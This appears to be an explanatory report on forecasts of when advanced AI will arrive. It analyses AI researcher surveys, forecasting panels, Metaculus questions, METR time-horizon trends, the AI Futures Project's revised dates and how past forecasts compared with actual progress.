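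Researchers revised their views of particular tasks much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. On average, the median date for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of them it moved later. Researchers may therefore have changed their HLMI date because of a general impression that progress was faster, since they don't seem to have reached it by adding up progress on specific tasks. In 2023, 60% of researchers said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their career, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

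### Did individual researchers change their minds?

The median forecast can move between survey waves because researchers change their minds or because different researchers answer. Invitations for each wave go to whoever has published recently, so comparing waves can't separate these two causes.

In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked people who had answered the 2016 survey to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the group's median moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. A fresh sample of researchers surveyed at the same time gave a median of 2060, close to the 2016 result.

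This is weak evidence that individuals did not move their forecasts earlier between 2016 and 2019. The study ended too early to cover the much larger revision after 2022.

The later revision, which moved the median by 13 years in about 15 months, most likely happened because many researchers changed their minds. The evidence for this is indirect, and nobody can confirm it without asking the same people twice. The 2023 survey drew on six venues and the 2022 survey on two, which could have brought in people with different opinions, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues answered much like those from the old ones. The mix of researchers would also have had to change a great deal in that time to move the median so far.

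### Asking for a year or a probability

AI researchers who are asked to name a year expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner than those who are asked to name a probability. In 2023, the median raw answer was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts.

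| Question in the 2023 survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

A typical researcher in the first group thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while a typical researcher in the second group gave it a 30% chance over the same period. AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so the two groups presumably held similar views beforehand.

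It isn't clear why this happens, but people may be reacting to the numbers in the question. Someone asked about "10 years" may think that is very soon, give a low probability, and then raise it only modestly for later years. Someone asked about a "10%" chance has to name a year, and may be willing to name one just five years away because the chance is so small.

The published date of 2047 combines the answers of the two groups. If AI Impacts had asked everyone for a year, it would have been about 2040. But every wave has used both forms of the question, so the wording affects the date more than the trend. Even the later of the two 2023 medians, at 34 years away, was closer than the combined 2022 median of 37 years.

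### Why do tasks and occupations give such different dates?

In each of the first three waves, the median date for full automation was at least 69 years after the median date for HLMI. These dates seem inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. But different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to hold both views.

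Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences between the questions. The HLMI question includes an instruction, missing from the other, to assume that science will continue undisturbed. Before answering the other question, people are also asked to think about specific occupations, including one that they expect to be among the last automated. This second difference seems more likely to matter, because people who have just thought about a job that seems hard to automate, such as midwifery, will probably give a later date for automating every job.

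Another result from the 2023 survey supports the view that the earlier date is closer to what researchers believe. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years to reach human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is a rough check, because it assumes a constant rate of progress and covers one area of AI at a time.

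The literal wording supports the later date. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI a very high bar because it covers every task, not only intellectual ones. The 2023 aggregate nevertheless gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which would literally mean that within four years unaided machines could fix a leaking roof and fit a child's shoes more cheaply than any person. Researchers probably did not mean this. Many were probably picturing something closer to AGI, and the questions about named occupations may have forced others to take "every" literally.

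The gap is now 56 years, the smallest so far, but still far too large for two descriptions of nearly the same event.

Most people probably hear only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only that date, one also gave the date for full automation, and 13 gave neither.

### How much depends on the averaging?

Adamczewski also tested the statistical choices used to turn the raw answers into the published curve. The gamma distribution fit some individuals' answers poorly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that match all three points exactly, the aggregate hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

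How individual answers are combined matters more. Averaging the years people name doesn't work, because a few people enter enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts avoids this by averaging probabilities, but a minority with strong views can still change the mean a lot. If five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 0%, 0%, 2%, 10% and 80%, the mean is about 18% and the median is 2%.

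The real answers were nearly as lopsided. One large cluster of respondents gave full automation almost no chance by 2080 or 2100, while another was almost certain of it. A date such as 2116 may therefore reflect the views of very few researchers. The mean probability of full automation passes 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because the doubters' low estimates pull it down.

Adamczewski's own estimate uses the median probability in each year and gives equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations. The probability reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Most of the difference between 2073 and 2047 comes from merging the two questions. When Adamczewski kept them apart, the median dates came out close to the published ones. He has very little confidence that the median is a better choice than the mean, and only moderate confidence in merging the questions.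 If thinking about the hardest occupation biases people's answers, merging the questions reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

His recommendation to show how much researchers disagree is easier to accept. The middle half of respondents put the chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts' charts show a band around the average that is narrow because the sample is large, but a reader could easily mistake it for agreement.

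The raw answers also moved earlier, so the trend isn't a product of the statistics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, reports median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. By 2023 the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. The 50% answer moved from 2116 to 2093, which is 23 years earlier, compared with 20 years in the fitted aggregate.

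### What researchers say about danger

In the survey's 2024 wave, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. The question covers both outcomes, so these figures don't measure how likely researchers think extinction alone is. Grace suspects that many respondents have something other than extinction in mind.

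More researchers worried about familiar harms than about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about AI spreading false information over the next thirty years. Around 70% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make things such as engineered viruses, and 46% about AI with badly set goals. Researchers disagreed about the pace of development. When asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

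### Who answers, and who doesn't

The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so the people who replied could easily differ from those who didn't. Debate about this has mostly concerned the answers on risk. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if researchers who worry about catastrophe were three times as likely to respond as those who don't, correcting for this would lower the share giving at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction from about 40% to 20%.

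Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that a response rate of about 10% is normal for a mailing list this long, and a similar survey of AI researchers that had a response rate of only 4%. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey reached the end, so the questions about extinction did not drive many people away. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else.

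These replies answer the concern well for risk, but they don't settle it for dates. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", which may appeal more to researchers who think progress is fast. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field.

The limited direct evidence on dates points the other way. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to take part in the 2023 survey, and they expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did. If they had responded at the same rate as others, the median date would have been slightly earlier.

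AI Impacts also thinks its survey probably reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on. This probably makes the median forecast later, since Field and colleagues found company researchers more inclined than academics to believe in explosive growth. Including more of them wouldn't necessarily make the survey more accurate, because although they have seen unreleased systems, their money and reputations also depend on rapid progress.

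### Are AI researchers any good at forecasting?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts. We therefore can't check whether events that researchers give a 50% chance happen half the time.

People without practice in probabilities may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which the FAQ discusses, one group read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace replies that she knows of only one study with this result, and that someone who means 0.0001% but wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents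 also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a rounded version of a tiny number. This reply is fairly convincing for the risk answers, but it doesn't help much with the dates, where the survey's own comparison of wordings shows that answers are unstable.

Grace accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. The answers differ so widely that most must be far wrong, although the errors could partly cancel when the answers are combined. She argues that the forecasts are still useful because governments have to act on some view of the future, stated or not, and a large group of informed people is often a better guide than a minister's advisers. She also thinks the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a reason to trust a forecast of 2042 over one of 2035 or 2060.

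The latest survey's results were also old when they appeared. Researchers answered in December 2024, before the release of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and AI Impacts published the results 21 months later. The FAQ that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025 described them as "coming soon". In the same FAQ, Grace argues for releasing results early, because journals are slow and AI survey results are much more interesting sooner than later. The 2023 survey's results came out more than a year before the journal version. The 21-month delay matters because the median forecast moved by 13 years in less time than that, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

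Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer but much weaker poll, which the publication Cybernews conducted online with 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That definition leaves out physical work and cost, so the answers can't be compared with the HLMI date of 2042. About half of the researchers said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

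## How do forecasting panels and trend models set their dates, and why have the dates moved both ways?

Besides surveying researchers, forecasters use panels and trend models to predict when advanced AI will arrive. A panel is a group of people, often including experienced forecasters, who answer questions repeatedly over time. A trend model extends a measure that has grown steadily, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, to estimate when it will reach a chosen level. As of late 2026, these methods give dates from 2027 to the 2050s. The best-known trend forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

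### What "if it happens" does to a date

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members are AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI. The median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups gave that condition an 80% chance.

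The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line between the experts' 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065 puts their even-odds date at about 2057, roughly seven years later than the headline date. This is approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.

The experts gave a 25% conditional chance of arrival by 2039, which the same adjustment lowers to 20% overall. Their 2050 date therefore doesn't rule out the 2030s.

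The institute's demanding definition of AGI also makes the date later. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not qualify if it were a mediocre air traffic controller.

Unlike the survey of AI researchers, LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. This modest shift concerns AI's impact, so it doesn't show whether the same people also changed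 their AGI dates.

### Metaculus's two questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines the answers. It has had two questions on general AI since 2020. In the easier one, people forecast when a single system will be "weakly general". The system must pass a Turing test of the kind required for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must also answer questions that depend on what a pronoun refers to, match a good student on the maths section of the SAT, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

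The harder question requires the system to pass the two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, average 90% on a set of exams in dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems on the first attempt.

In 2020 Metaculus's median date for the harder question was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to about 2031. On 26 July 2026 Metaculus listed it as October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The site's median for the easier question dropped to the late 2020s during 2022, reached about 2026 in 2023, and stood at August 2028 in July 2026. In 2020 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, had put his own median for the easier question at 2041, according to the AI Futures Project.

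The dates therefore came forward by decades and then slipped by a year or two. Some of the slippage is unavoidable, since a forecaster who predicted 2026 has to choose a later date if 2026 is half over and nothing has happened. The criteria for resolving the question probably also push the dates back. Models can already do the maths paper, but the Loebner Prize has stopped running, and somebody would have to organise an equivalent test before the question could resolve. Forecasters could move their dates for either reason without thinking that AI has slowed down.

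### How METR measures a time horizon

Most trend forecasts start from METR's time horizon. The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results is in essence

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/k).

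In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If we take 16 hours as exact, k is about 0.85 and the curve gives a 99% horizon of only four minutes, though the curve is less trustworthy at such extremes. People can disagree about the same model because they need different levels of reliability. A researcher who can check the output and try again cares about the 50% horizon, while a hospital that can't check every answer needs something closer to 99%.

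Long horizons are hard to measure because METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If a model completes nearly everything, METR can tell only that the 50% point lies beyond its longest tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make because METR has to know how long a skilled person takes. For a month-long task, someone has to spend a month doing it, or METR has to guess. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the difficulty in February, when much of the technology business was already waiting for each new point on METR's chart.

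METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

### From three hours to a working year

Suppose that AI will transform software work once a model can complete, 80% of the time, a project that takes a person a full working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from the 3.1 hours of May 2026, the number of doublings needed is

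log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 33 | Early 2029 |
| 4 months | 37 | Mid-2029 |
| 5.5 months | 51 | August 2030 |
| 7 months | 65 | Late 2031 |

The choice of target, though much debated, affects the forecast date less than the doubling time does. At four months per doubling, raising the target 36-fold, from one working month to three working years, moves the date 21 months, from April 2028 to the end of 2029. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by 28 months.

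The result depends mainly on the doubling time staying constant for nine more doublings. If it went back to seven months at the end of 2026, as in one scenario in *METR Time Horizons*, the date would be spring 2031. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the date would be mid-2028. Under that last assumption, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months (4 / 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. Nobody can rule out acceleration, since AI may help to build better AI, but a forecaster who assumes it is assuming much of the conclusion.

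### Is a horizon on test tasks a horizon at work?

METR's horizon comes from software tasks that a computer can score, but the horizon varies with the kind of task, even within software. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely, estimates in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the 50% horizon is around 20 times METR's figure on software tasks whose results are especially easy to check. It had expected about four times. On tasks picked at random from the daily work of AI companies, it thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than METR's figure.

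The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall on real work is far larger. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. He finds 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

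A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it delays the date by only 20 months. If the doubling time is four months, a projection that starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 reaches a working year in early 2031.

Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, the four-month doubling time is wrong for real work and the dates in the table above are far too early. But four months is a short period for judging a trend, and staff tend to give a better assistant harder jobs, which would hide some of its improvement. Part of Naam's disagreement with Redwood may also arise because he uses 80% success and compares the companies' data with extrapolated horizons rather than measured ones. Still, his figures are the best reason to doubt that METR's trend predicts when AI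 can do a programmer's job.

### Two forecasters who kept a record

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published the past median AGI forecasts of its two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call top-expert-dominating AI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported for both forecasters.

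| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The 2070 is a reconstruction from Kokotajlo's answer to a Metaculus question, where he gave a 30% chance by 2040.

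Changing a forecast in both directions is usually a good sign. A forecaster who expects the next piece of news to make the date earlier should move it now, so later revisions should be about equally likely to go either way. Lifland's date moved from 2060 to 2031 and got earlier with every revision, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly. He has said that he used to discount early dates because people drawn to AI tend to favour them, and that he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

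*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, pass human level in the middle of that year and become vastly superhuman soon after. Kokotajlo had already moved his median to 2028 because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, which estimates when AI will max out existing benchmarks and then adds time for what benchmarks leave out. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later because he had corrected errors in the group's model and because a METR experiment found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The group's new model, released in December 2025, gave still later dates.

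### Where the 2034 story came from

News reports of the December model often gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's new date. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* retold a Guardian article, giving 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence. In Japan, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gave May 2031 for AI that programs almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence, and described this as a delay of about four years.

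Confusing modal dates with median dates made the delay look longer than it was. According to the AI Futures Project, many reporters also took the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, but the site used Lifland's settings by default. The site produced those dates by setting every input to its median and running the model once, so they were not the medians of anyone's forecast. A single run like this can give a very different answer from the median of many runs. Suppose a project has two steps, and each takes one, two or nine years with equal odds. Adding the two medians gives 4 years, but the median total across all nine combinations is 10 years.

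In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was December 2030. An article from late 2026 that says he has moved his AGI forecast to 2034 is repeating news from January and has both the milestone and the forecaster wrong.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI field's claims, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* in November 2025 that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably won't arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which is closer to even odds that it will. Marcus was right that governments and investors had treated an uncertain scenario as a schedule.

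### Why the dates came forward in 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues set earlier dates for the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates partly because METR had released a new version of its measurements and three newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Both also now thought horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

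Most of the revision came from the shorter doubling time, for which there are data. A smaller part came from lowering the target, which was a personal judgement about one model. The record 80% horizon in April was about 1.5 hours, roughly 12 doublings short of the earlier target of three working years. Shortening each doubling by a month and a half brings the date forward by 18 months. Lowering the target to one working year removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months.

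At a constant four months per doubling, though, 1.5 hours would not grow to 2,000 hours until about October 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier because his model includes AI speeding up AI research in the meantime.

A reader on the forum LessWrong asked what evidence would move the dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) even earlier. The reply was studies of "uplift", meaning how many times more work people get done with AI than without it, and the revenue of AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added both to the model in August. The model assumes that the gain from uplift (0.2 for an uplift of 1.2) grows roughly exponentially while full automation is still far off. The dates became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo then gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers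 alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

### The METR report and the return to 2027

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, which includes unreleased models, improvement was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

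METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 as their estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

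Five days after the METR report, they announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They based these forecasts on several extrapolations.

| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try next | July or September 2027 |
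| Uplift reported by Anthropic's staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift in software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every method in the table depends on METR's report or on Anthropic's data about itself. If those are misleading, all the dates will be wrong. The last row is the weakest. In that method, a forecaster runs the model thousands of times with different settings and discards every run without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which leaves only the few per cent of runs that were most extreme to begin with. This is the right way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound, but such a miss is more naturally explained by a fault in the model.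 Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault and reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had written in a hurry and might have made errors.

METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed with many of the findings but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

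Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises further weaknesses that METR pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current growth look fast by comparison. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, though it said it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

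The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. The cause matters for the dates because a speed-up that comes from AI can reinforce itself, while one that comes from spending lasts only as long as spending keeps growing.

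Like LEAP's dates, the new ones are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although they call for a slowdown. Suppose someone puts the chance of white-collar automation before 2028 at 50% without a slowdown, a figure from the middle of their range. If that person also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall probability falls to 35%.

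### Other statements from October and November 2026

Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. According to NDTV, which hosted the event, he qualified this by saying that AI's abilities are "spiky", so a model can solve old problems in mathematics and still lack common sense.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected statements from November. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board and speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, whose biological anchors forecast had pointed to about 2050, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Christiano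 was describing a risk worth preparing for, and Cotra was describing what follows from extending a trend without corrections, so neither gave a median date. Mother Jones adds that even among people who worry about such risks, most expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the shift was in the right direction but that some people were overdoing it. On 18 November he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised if none had arrived by the end of 2028. He also asked why METR's report had surprised anyone, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same for months. That is a reasonable complaint about forecasters who ignored the companies, but the companies had an interest in seeming to be ahead, so there was good reason to want an outside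 check.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. This date is a target, not a forecast, but it is later than the dates Lifland and colleagues now give.

The slower forecasts are partly about different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at one profession, while LEAP's AGI must excel in every office job, and the researchers' 2042 date is for machines that can do every task, including physical ones. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the last in 2042 if they think automated research would take years to produce machines that can do everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it would take much less time.

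The slower forecasts are also older. The AI researchers' forecasts date from December 2024, the LEAP panel's from spring 2026, and Metaculus's from July. All of them predate METR's report, so they can't show whether those forecasters would find it as alarming as the AI Futures Project did.

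## Has AI progressed faster or slower than forecasters expected?

Since 2022, AI systems' scores on tests of ability and AI companies' revenue have both risen faster than most forecasters expected. But AI has had little measurable effect on employment or economic output, which is what most forecasters predicted. Driverless cars are years behind the dates executives gave.

### The 2022 tournament

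In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts entered a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Among other things, they forecast how well AI would do on three tests: MATH (competition problems for school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). They also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

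| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A general jump in the ability of language models probably raised all four scores, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying each group's probabilities together gives the experts a joint probability about 65 times higher than the superforecasters', but this calculation is valid only if the four results were independent.

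Overall, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by the time of the review. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change than experts in both green technology and AI, which made them more accurate than experts on hydrogen but less accurate on AI.

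Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. Many questions favored the rules because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Participants who scored well were no more or less worried about human extinction than the rest, so we can't use the scores to decide whose view of the danger to trust.

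### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most people who made forecasts in 2025 underestimated AI progress, even though they had already seen ChatGPT and its successors. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it. Todd sits on the LEAP panel, so he was also assessing his own forecasts.

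Epoch AI reviewed a separate survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were much more bullish than most AI researchers.

The table compares forecasts from both reviews with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. Annualised revenue is current income scaled up to a full year.

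| Measure and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (median in Epoch AI's review) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
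| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (median in Epoch AI's review) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The two FrontierMath outcomes are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI, which runs the test, issued a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The September score presumably comes from the new version, so the corrections may account for part of the rise from 40% to 94%. Todd's forecast was still too slow, because AI had passed 32% on the old version a year before he expected. Todd also says that AI reached a three-hour time horizon in April, but METR published the measurement in May.

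The enthusiasts in Epoch AI's review predicted most test scores well. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems. They were too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% actual), and for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% predicted, 82% actual). Some had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, for fear of drawing attention to what their models could do in a cyberattack.

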